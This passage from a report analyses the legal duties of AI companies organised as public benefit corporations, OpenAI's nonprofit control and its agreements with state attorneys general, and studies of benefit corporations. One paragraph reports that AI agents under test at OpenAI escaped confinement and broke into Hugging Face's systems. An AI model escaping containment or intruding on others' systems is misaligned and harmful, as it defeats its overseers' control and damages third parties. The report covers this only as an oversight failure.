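More than 30 states also have constituency statutes, which apply to ordinary companies. Most date from the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, when legislatures wanted boards to be able to reject bids that would close local factories. These laws generally permit directors to consider workers, suppliers and towns as well as shareholders, but do not require them to. Delaware has never passed such a law.

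| | What directors must do for people other than shareholders | Independent standard | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware PBC | Balance their interests and the stated benefit against shareholders' returns | Optional | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed |
| Benefit corporation under the model statute | Consider them, and pursue a general public benefit | Required | Directors, shareholders with 2%, and anyone the charter or bylaws name |
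| Ordinary company under a constituency statute | Nothing, though they may consider them | None | Nobody |
| Certified B Corp | Whatever the company's legal form requires | B Lab's | B Lab, by withdrawing the certificate |

### Partnerships and LLCs

A Delaware corporation can shield its directors from damages for carelessness, but it cannot abolish their duty of loyalty. Limited partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) have much more freedom, because the contract among their owners can expand, restrict or remove the fiduciary duties of the people in charge. But the contract cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which bars each side from exploiting gaps in the agreement to cheat the other.

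OpenAI used this freedom in 2019, when it set up a limited partnership to take investors' money. The partnership agreement put the duty to OpenAI's mission and its 2018 Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The Charter is a published statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. Investors signed agreements accepting this priority, even if it meant losing their entire stake. Not For Private Gain points out that the LLC that later housed the business kept the mission first.

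This duty was much stronger than a PBC's. The directors of a PBC may put investors second in a particular decision, whereas OpenAI's agreement required it whenever profit and the mission conflicted. An investor who objected would have had to persuade a court to disregard a contract he had signed.

A contract's weakness is that the people who made it can replace it. "Humanity" was not a party to OpenAI's agreement and had no vote when OpenAI turned the business into a PBC in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old and new structures, the mission used to rank above profit generally but now does so only in decisions on safety and security. In those decisions, OpenAI's charter requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety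 and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The phrase would have to be read very broadly to cover prices, free access or dividends, so the ordinary balancing duty probably governs those.

Founders can also use an LLC agreement to release themselves from duties to investors and the public, and then run the business for their own benefit. An LLC protects a mission only if someone writes it into the agreement and someone else has the power and a reason to enforce it.

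### The duties of a nonprofit's directors

The directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its purpose and can pursue revenue only to carry it out. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its founding document rules out operating for "the private gain of any person", as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* emphasizes. Its directors therefore have no investors whose interests they must weigh against the mission.

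Members of the public generally cannot enforce this duty either, but the attorney general can enforce it on their behalf. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Humanity has no such representative against Anthropic, which is a PBC. The attorney general is an elected official with a limited budget and many other cases, and may decide not to sue.

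Having a nonprofit above a PBC is also awkward when the same people sit on both boards, as almost all of OpenAI's directors do. They must serve only the mission at nonprofit meetings, but at PBC meetings they must usually balance it against investors' returns.

### What the two charters promise

Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "long-term benefit". OpenAI's stated public benefit is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its agreement with California's attorney general requires the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation to have the same mission.

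Anthropic's promise describes an activity, building AI responsibly, and the purpose of doing it. A director can therefore argue that ordinary commercial work serves the public benefit, since selling the company's models pays for developing and maintaining more of them. OpenAI's promise describes an outcome for the whole world, which no single company can ensure. Although this promise sounds more demanding, outsiders would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had failed to keep it rather than fallen short for reasons beyond its control.

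Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's stated purpose mentions sharing money. The word "all" in OpenAI's mission suggests that a technology that enriched a few people and harmed the rest would not be good enough. Yet if everyone became slightly better off while investors received almost all the gains, AGI would still have benefited all of humanity. Anthropic's directors could reasonably cite the word "long-term" to delay sharing anything, arguing that reinvesting now will help more people later.

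OpenAI's older documents contain more about distribution. The nonprofit's original 2015 certificate gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. In 2025, Delaware's attorney general still described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution of such technology". Both refer to distributing the technology, not the profits from it. Fortune quotes OpenAI's description of its earlier plan for carrying out the mission, which was mainly to build safe AGI and "share the benefits". Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings. Those statements describe a nonprofit's work to the tax authorities, and changing one does not amend the charter.

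The first of OpenAI's 2018 principles is broadly distributed benefits. It commits the company to use any influence over how AGI is deployed for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. The 2019 partnership agreement gave the principles priority over profit. Since the restructuring, OpenAI has had to publish them and treat them as the way it will carry out its mission, but this requirement comes from its agreements with attorneys general, not its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain argues that another of the principles, a promise to stop competing with a safer rival that is close to building AGI, would be legally binding only if the PBC wrote it into that certificate. The same reasoning applies to the commitment to distribute benefits broadly.

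### Two decisions about free access

Suppose a listed PBC's board decides to give people in the world's poorest countries free access to its best AI model, at a cost of $2 billion. For Anthropic, this would be slightly more than three months' adjusted operating profit. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion.

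A hedge fund with enough stock to sue might argue that the directors have given away its money. The directors could respond by showing that they studied the cost, discussed the effect on returns and concluded that the public benefit was worth it. If none of them had a personal stake in the project, the fund would have to persuade a judge that no sensible person would spend that much on the company's stated purpose, and it would very probably lose.

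An ordinary company's board could probably win too, by describing the users as future customers. The PBC's directors don't need that argument. They can record in the minutes that the project will never make money and that they are doing it to help poor people. Similar candor got craigslist's directors into trouble. There is presumably a limit, since a board that gave away everything the company earned would find it hard to explain how it had balanced shareholders' interests at all.

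Suppose the same board looks at the same figures and votes no. A teacher in Malawi who would have used the model can't sue, because the directors owe her no duty. A charity that owns $2 million of the stock can, but the directors could answer that the money would do more good in safety research, that the company needs it for computing power to keep up with less careful rivals, or just that shareholders' interests weigh more this year. The charity would have to show that no sensible person could agree, which is no easier for it than it was for the hedge fund.

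The charity would have its best chance if the board had made its decision carelessly. If the chief executive told the board that free access was bad for the share price and the directors voted without discussing the public benefit, a judge might find that they had not made an informed decision or balanced the interests they were required to consider. Even then, the court would probably just order the board to consider the question properly, and the board could refuse again and keep a better record of its discussion. A real conflict of interest would be more serious, for example if a director owned a business selling a rival service in the same countries.

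Goldblatt argues that this protection has the opposite effect at OpenAI. Delaware designed the PBC for companies that start out seeking profit and add a public purpose, and the law shields directors who sacrifice some profit for that purpose. OpenAI started with the mission, so the same law now shields directors who move toward profit, and there is no benchmark for testing whether they have moved too far. The statute's wording supports his argument, since it protects an informed and disinterested decision whether it favors profit or the public purpose.

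A real dispute in February 2026 closely resembled the two cases. The US Department of War wanted broad discretion over how to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic turned down a contract because of concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed an agreement that it said had stronger guardrails than the one Anthropic had been negotiating. The Grunin Center concludes that the benefit corporation form did not constrain either choice. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of the companies' leaders.

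PBC status is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep a promise of free access. Keeping the promise costs $2 billion, and the expected legal penalty for abandoning it is close to zero, so a company that cared only about money would keep it only if its reputation were worth at least that much. PBC status does mean that directors who want to be generous can't easily claim that the law stopped them.

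There is also a reasonable argument for weak enforcement. If anyone could sue an AI company for failing to benefit humanity, judges would have to decide how it should price its products, which they are no better qualified to do than they were to plan Henry Ford's factories. Competitors could also use lawsuits to slow the company down.

A more precise charter would avoid some of these problems. An article in Tech Policy Press urged OpenAI to spell out in its PBC charter what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity. If a charter merely named free access for poor countries as the public benefit, the directors would still have to balance it against returns and could decide to provide very little. A fixed rule, such as spending 3% of revenue on free access, would leave them much less discretion, because directors have no authority to break the charter. The board and the holders of a majority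 of the shares could still remove the rule, unless the charter also required the consent of someone who wanted to keep it.

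## What benefit corporations have done in practice

The balancing duty leaves directors so much discretion that the law's text alone is not enough to tell whether it changes what they do. Researchers have therefore examined benefit corporations' reports, fundraising, charters and social ratings. None of the main studies shows that the legal form itself makes a company behave better, and several suggest that adopting it places very little burden on a company.

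Benefit corporations are hard to count. The Grunin Center's figure of nearly 7,000 leaves out Delaware and many other states. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) fills the largest gap with data from Delaware's Division of Corporations, which had registered 5,588 PBCs by the end of 2024. That brings the total above 12,000, though many of these companies may exist only on paper. Colorado, for example, lists 3,057, but only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026. The form's popularity may have peaked, since founders registered about 700 new PBCs in Delaware in 2020 and about 400 in 2023.

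### Missing reports

Most state laws require a benefit corporation to publish an annual report on the good it has done, which makes compliance easy to check. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Twenty-three had closed, merged or become inactive. Eight of the 100 still active had a report, while Murray had expected that between 30% and 60% would.

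Murray searched the websites of 76 companies for reports and tried to contact the other 24, which had no website. He did all of this in one week so that managers could not hear about the study and rush to write one. Two of the 24 replied, and both admitted they had no report. Some of the 22 that did not reply may have been close to shutting down, but leaving out all 22 raises the compliance rate only to about 10%.

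One manager told Murray that her company had no report because it had no revenue yet, although the law makes no such exception. Small budgets probably contributed too, and few states set a penalty for failing to report. These were small companies in the first years of a new law, so the result is a poor guide to how a rich AI developer would behave. It is better evidence about enforcement, because 92 of 100 companies had apparently broken one of the simplest rules in the statute. The study would be hard to repeat in Delaware, where a PBC only has to send its statement to shareholders.

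### Raising money from investors

In theory, a company that may put the public first should appeal less to investors who want a return. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, tested whether this holds for venture capital, the money that specialist funds put into young companies. They found 707 funding rounds in 295 Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, worth over $2.5 billion in total, and compared them with nearly 22,000 rounds in which the same investors had backed ordinary companies.

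The typical PBC raised less, and the gap was widest among the more mature companies:

| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, ordinary companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator (a training program for start-ups) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

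Only 75 of the PBC rounds were in the last group. PBCs still raised slightly less after the researchers controlled for industry, year, stage and company age.

Chen and Mezzanotti, whose data run to 2024, found no such disadvantage. Among Delaware start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies. The average PBC round was also slightly larger, at $20.3 million against $18.8 million. The difference in average size is weaker evidence than the difference in how many companies found funding, because a few huge rounds can pull up an average, and Anthropic, a PBC since 2021, has raised several.

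Investors might accept the PBC form because they share the company's mission, or because they don't expect it to cost them anything. Chen and Mezzanotti have good evidence for the first explanation. After a venture firm raised a fund that mentioned social impact, it became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in any given year. More than 20 states have limited their public pension funds, a major source of venture firms' money, to considering only financial returns. In those states, PBCs' share of venture deals fell by 0.9 percentage points, a large drop given an average share of 1.2%.

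The second explanation probably matters too. Nine of the ten investors involved in the most PBC funding by value before 2020 were ordinary profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. In a 2020 paper on the value of the form, the law professors Fisch and Solomon argued that PBCs are unlikely to act differently from other companies, because shareholders have the same powers over both.

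Investors readily accept benefit corporations, which is good news for an AI developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars. But it also means that adopting the form takes little sacrifice, so a founder who cares only about money could easily adopt it too.

### PBCs on the stock market

The few PBCs that have listed their shares include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and Veeva, which makes software for drug companies. ABC News noted that all are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. At its peak in 2021, Veeva was worth roughly $50 billion, about 3% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

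Veeva went public in 2013 as an ordinary company, so when it became a benefit corporation in 2021, its existing shareholders had to accept a duty that might cost them money. They approved the change by an overwhelming majority. They were giving up little, because Veeva's stated benefit is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs, which a successful software company would probably do anyway. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether shareholders would accept a purpose that required Veeva to forgo profitable business.

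The best study of listed PBCs is Dammann's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024). He compared the charters of all 19 that had listed by the end of 2023, apart from those that did so by merging with a shell company, with the charters of ordinary Delaware companies. He matched each PBC with 20 companies of similar size that had been public for as long.

Only four of the 19 PBCs required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status or rewrite the public benefit. Thirteen of the other 15 set a higher threshold for changing other parts of their charters, so their lawyers clearly knew how to make a clause hard to remove but had not done so for the mission. Nine of the 19 had a class of shares with extra votes, which can help founders keep control, but this protects the mission only while the founders still care about it.

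Dammann also compared ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and found no statistically significant difference between PBCs and their matches. Such scores are a crude measure of conduct, and in a sample of 19 companies only a large difference would be detectable. However, 16 of the 19 had obtained B Lab's certification for themselves or a subsidiary, so most had at least met an outside standard that the law did not require.

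Dammann thinks the weak charters may partly reflect inexperience. Most of the law firms had taken only one PBC public, and those with more experience tended to write stronger commitments. He concludes that legislators should wait before tightening the rules. That seems reasonable for companies selling shoes or insurance, where a few more years of weak charters would do little harm, but less persuasive for AI developers, whose most important decisions may come before the lawyers gain much more experience.

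### Why comparisons can mislead

Founders who already care about a cause are more likely to choose the PBC form. If a study found that PBCs gave far more to charity than ordinary companies, this selection effect, rather than the law, might explain the entire difference.

PBCs can give away a larger share of profits than ordinary companies even if the legal form does not change what any company gives. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have founders who would give away 5% of profits under any legal form, and the other 80 give nothing. If 15 of the generous companies and five of the others become PBCs, the average PBC gives away 3.75% of its profits and the average ordinary company about 0.3%, a twelvefold difference.

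Warby Parker became known for giving away a pair of glasses for every pair it sold. It was doing this as an ordinary company when Dorff and colleagues checked Delaware's records in November 2020, and it became a public benefit corporation later. The researchers also point out that the donated glasses are a cheaper kind than the ones it sells, so the policy costs less than it seems to.

*A Strong First Step* (2026), an article on PBCs and governance reform, makes the case for the form. It argues that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit. They probably will, but such a board might have done the same in an ordinary company, where the business judgment rule would usually have protected it.

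Investors' choices also make it harder to tell what effect the public benefit corporation (PBC) form has. Chen and Mezzanotti identified 372 companies that both converted to PBC status and raised venture capital. Nearly 80% converted in or after the quarter of their first venture investment, when the investors could often have blocked the change. Founders and investors with similar views seem to be adopting the form together. PBCs were also at least as likely to go public as the same investors' other companies, but Chen and Mezzanotti do not claim that the form caused this.

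A more convincing test would use a legal change that applied to companies whether or not they wanted it. Chen and Mezzanotti cite a study of one such change, by Bennett, Stulz and Wang. After Nevada gave managers more freedom to pursue goals other than shareholders' wealth, the state's listed companies had weaker governance and invested less. So changing directors' legal duties can affect what companies do, though there is no sign that the public gained. The managers of those companies had not chosen a public mission, so the result may not apply to founders who have.

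Selection effects matter most when a company's leaders change. If Anthropic has behaved well because of its founders' beliefs, its record is a poor guide to what later directors will do under the same law.

### The scarcity of court rulings

Court rulings could show what the balancing duty requires in a hard case. In 2021, eight years after Delaware created the PBC, Dorff and colleagues described the lack of case law on directors' duties as one of the main obstacles to wider use of the form. In 2026, Chen and Mezzanotti still based their description of managers' flexibility on how practitioners generally read the law rather than on any ruling.

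The scarcity of rulings against boards does not show that boards have been doing their duty. For a court to rule against a board, a shareholder with a large enough stake must notice the neglect, care enough to pay for a lawsuit, refuse to settle, and then win under a standard that is very lenient to boards. If such shareholders noticed one case of neglect in five, sued over one in ten of those, and won one suit in ten, there would be 500 cases of neglect for every ruling against a board.

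The missing benefit reports show how a breach can go unpunished. Customers had no standing to sue the companies Murray studied, even the two that admitted having no report. Dorff and colleagues add that state officials had shown little interest in enforcing the reporting rules.

Lawyers had warned that PBC directors might not be adequately protected when they weighed competing purposes. The lack of cases suggests that shareholders have not been suing generous boards in large numbers.

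### How xAI left the form

Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary corporation in March 2023 and amended its charter the next month to become a benefit corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute, its new purpose was to have an overall "material positive impact on society and the environment". The wording comes almost directly from the model statute and does not mention AI. Most outsiders learned of the change late that year, when news sites such as Gizmodo picked up a report in The Information. The Decoder explained that Nevada law would require xAI to publish an annual report on its public impact.

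In May 2024, after 13 months as a benefit corporation, xAI amended its charter to give up that status without announcing it. That November, it joined Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission, and told the court that it was a Nevada benefit corporation. It repeated this in May 2025.

Other people also continued to describe xAI as a benefit corporation after it had stopped being one. In May 2025 Sam Altman named xAI as one of the AI developers that had made the public benefit corporation (PBC) "the standard for-profit structure", and gave this as a reason for OpenAI to become one. Fortune (2025) also listed xAI among the PBCs that month. JD Supra's legal commentary *From Algorithms to Altruism* analyzed the risks and rewards of xAI's PBC status, although the company no longer had it. In July, 14 months after the change, the Future of Life Institute (2025) still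 described xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in its safety index.

LASST, a nonprofit that does legal work on the safety of science and technology, revealed the amendment in August 2025. It had been on file with the state of Nevada all along, but few people had thought to check for it.

xAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving, such as avoiding paperwork. Even so, the people who controlled the company could end its commitment without asking anyone outside it, and for more than a year they paid no price in reputation because almost nobody knew. Nor did anyone work out from xAI's behavior that its directors' duties had changed. That is weak evidence, since the company was barely a year old when it left the form, but it is what one would expect if the status had made little difference.

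Anthropic could not give up its benefit corporation status so quietly now, because a listed company has to publicly disclose a proposed charter change before shareholders vote on it. The public would have time to object, but only shareholders could vote.

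## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its agreements with attorneys general

xAI's owners could end their public commitment with a filing in Nevada because nobody outside the company had a right to object. When OpenAI's leaders set out to change their company's structure in 2024, they had to negotiate with the attorneys general of two states for more than a year. A charity controlled OpenAI's business, and the law treats a charity's property differently from a company's.

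### Why attorneys general police charities

A charity's directors manage money that its founders and donors dedicated to a stated purpose, but they do not own it. They may sell the charity's property, but they must get a fair price and spend the proceeds on the same purpose. In the 1990s, for example, Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company. After pressure from state officials, two new health foundations received about $3 billion from the conversion.

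American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to enforce this rule. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to organize a lawsuit, and a charity that anyone could sue might spend its money on lawyers. Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because the founders incorporated it there. California's does because the state's charity law also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California, as the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI notes.

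An ordinary PBC has no such enforcer. But the attorneys general's authority covers the nonprofit and what it owns, not everything OpenAI's commercial arm does. They can influence the business mainly through the nonprofit's rights over it, which is why the 2024 plan to give up those rights mattered so much.

### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the plan OpenAI set out that December, the for-profit arm would become a PBC and run the business alone. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares and spend its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health and education.

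One objection concerned the price, because a charity that gives up a valuable business for too little in effect makes a gift to investors. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

Later that month the Not For Private Gain campaign published an open letter from former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, who argued that no price for the nonprofit's control would be fair. They thought the nonprofit could best carry out its mission by controlling a leading developer. It could not have used the money to buy control of a comparable AI company. The best reply is that a charity with tens of billions of dollars to spend might do more good than one with a power it rarely used. Whether it would depends on how much that power would matter in an emergency, which is very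 hard to estimate in advance.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI still disputed the critics' wider case, telling Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

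Working out the details took another five months. Only the attorneys general bargained on the public's behalf, and Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to help her judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. Microsoft, bargaining for itself, gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

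OpenAI's memorandum with California is dated October 27, 2025, and the company announced the next day that it had completed its restructuring. Attorney General Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets, on safety and on keeping OpenAI in California. California agreed not to object to the deal, and Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" with largely matching conditions, but neither state formally approved it. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and said the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the first plan.

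### Who chooses the directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is a mission guardian, meaning a body that investors did not choose and that has power over a company to protect its mission. Its power comes from a special class of shares called Class N, unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. As long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove directors, although the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. Even if someone else could remove a director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

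The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for several decisions besides changing its stated mission. These include:

- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions
- changing its corporate governance guidelines
- amending its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

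Without these approval rights, investors could take over gradually, for instance by creating a new class of voting shares, while leaving the Foundation's power to appoint directors formally in place.

### Decisions about safety

The PBC's certificate of incorporation says its directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they cannot drop this rule as they could an internal policy. The rule limits the reasons directors may act on more than the decisions they can reach. If they released a risky model to beat a rival's launch, they could not defend the decision by pointing to revenue, but they could argue that staying ahead of less careful competitors was the best way to make AGI benefit humanity.

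Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar quoted by Fortune, worries that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety because neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. The mission-only rule partly addresses this concern because it does mention safety, but the directors must still judge safety against a mission that doesn't define it.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more concrete powers. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's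 board, but he can observe all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

The committee has used these powers. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long. A short wait for missing test results would be much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than a month's delay that let a competitor launch first.

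In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. After the attack, the company took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

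Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its power to halt releases did not help because the models were still in testing. The committee also has authority over development, but its part-time directors can intervene only if they know what is happening. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a technical expert, Paul Christiano, to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and then founded a nonprofit research group. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

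### Terms on sharing the benefits

The agreements contain much less about who gains from AI than about safety.

| | Safety and security | Sharing the benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the PBC's directors may consider | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders' returns and the interests of people affected |
| Who can stop a particular decision | The Safety and Security Committee | Nobody with a similar power, though the Foundation can replace directors |
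| Specific duties | A separate committee chair, and notice to California's attorney general before material changes to the committee's authority | Free services for the Foundation, and a public report on the mission at least once a year |

The Foundation's right to free services could become valuable. The PBC must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A Foundation program to find new medicines could therefore use OpenAI's best models without paying. The PBC cannot end this arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

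The attorneys general secured the nonprofit a strong say in whether a model is safe enough to release, but they left the sharing of its benefits mostly to the directors. The memorandum sets no minimum for what the Foundation must spend or the PBC must distribute, and it has no rule on prices or free access. If OpenAI stopped offering a free version of ChatGPT, it would still have to publish the principles in its 2018 Charter, including broadly distributed benefits, and use them to carry out its mission. California could ask how the decision fitted those principles, but no term in the memorandum requires a free version.

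### The people on both boards

By late October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's conduct. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, sat only on the Foundation's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early.

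The overlap weakens the Foundation's main power, which is to replace the PBC's directors if they neglect the mission, because nine of the Foundation's 11 board members would be voting on their own removal. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. That goes too far, since Kolter has since testified to the delays and the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

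It could also weaken the committee. California must receive notice before the committee's authority changes, and the chair must come from outside the PBC's board, but the memorandum does not guarantee any member's position. If Kolter blocked an important release, the other directors could look for a new chair who met the same requirement.

Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties don't all favor OpenAI's investors, since customers want lower prices. But customers may also want new models quickly, which matters when the board decides whether to delay one.

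Taylor's testimony has added to the critics' doubts. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. But the question was about research staff, so Taylor may only have been describing who does the daily work.

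OpenAI argues that the structure combines a business able to raise enormous sums with a charity that legally controls it and shares in its success. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the Foundation argued that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance. Jennings, who spent a year examining the deal, says it requires "primacy for safety and security".

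Shared directors also have a practical advantage, because they know the business well and don't have to rely on its managers for information. But Kolter and Christiano get much of that knowledge as observers at the PBC's board meetings, without owing any duty to its investors. OpenAI could give more of the Foundation's directors the same role.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, asked a federal court to remove Altman from the leadership and undo the conversion to a for-profit business, steps the attorneys general had not taken. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion. Musk argued that he had given money to a charity meant to serve the public and that its leaders had turned it into a business that enriched them.

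Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses a gift, because the money is no longer theirs. California's nonprofit law allows suits over a breach of charitable trust by the charity's directors and officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he had to show that his donations had created binding obligations. An ordinary ChatGPT user could not have made that argument. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so he had his own reasons to want to weaken OpenAI.

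In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, as O'Brien reports. The finding did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a binding promise to donors, or whether the restructuring was a proper use of charitable assets. An appeals court would have to decide whether the suit was timely before it had any reason to consider either question.

The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's lawsuit, so his defeat does not stop them from acting. California's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information, and Bonta's office reserved all its rights.

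### How the agreements do on the five tests

The terms about control are specific enough for anyone to check, such as how many directors sit on only one board or whether 21 days have passed. The terms about purpose are much vaguer, because OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue, and "benefits all of humanity" could describe almost any successful product.

Breaches are hard to detect from outside OpenAI. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated only five of the 20 commitments it reviewed as plainly met. It presumed that eight more were met only because it had found no sign of a breach. OpenAI had not published the committee's contract or its first annual report, which was due that autumn. Even the two formal delays became public only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit.

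The attorneys general can see more of what OpenAI is doing. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The office can also hire experts to review major changes at the Foundation's expense, which helps because its own budget is limited.

California can enforce the memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court. Members of the public are not parties to it, so they have to persuade the attorney general to act, but they don't need to own OpenAI shares to ask for an investigation. Bonta's office announced one after the Hugging Face attack, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is a sign that this can work, though the investigation may end without a lawsuit.

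The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI without asking a court or the public. Other changes require only notice. The Foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice doesn't count as filed until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. An attorney general who objected would still have only about three weeks to prepare a case and ask a judge to block the change.

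The Foundation's board also decides whether to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation can appoint directors and exercise its approval rights only while it holds those shares. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require notice, and the directors would have to explain how it served the mission. OpenAI's directors already had a duty to the mission in 2024, when the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general seem to have done much more than that duty to stop them.

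The memorandum is weakest on penalties, since it sets no fine for a breach. A court could order OpenAI to comply, and California could argue that false information had released the state from its promise not to object to the restructuring. But undoing the restructuring would become harder with each new investor, and a judge might hesitate to take shares from people who had bought them in good faith. The larger risk to OpenAI is probably a long public dispute with a state government while the company is trying to raise money.

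### The planned sale of shares to the public

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share sale. It said it had not decided on the timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that by September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

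At the start of December, OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

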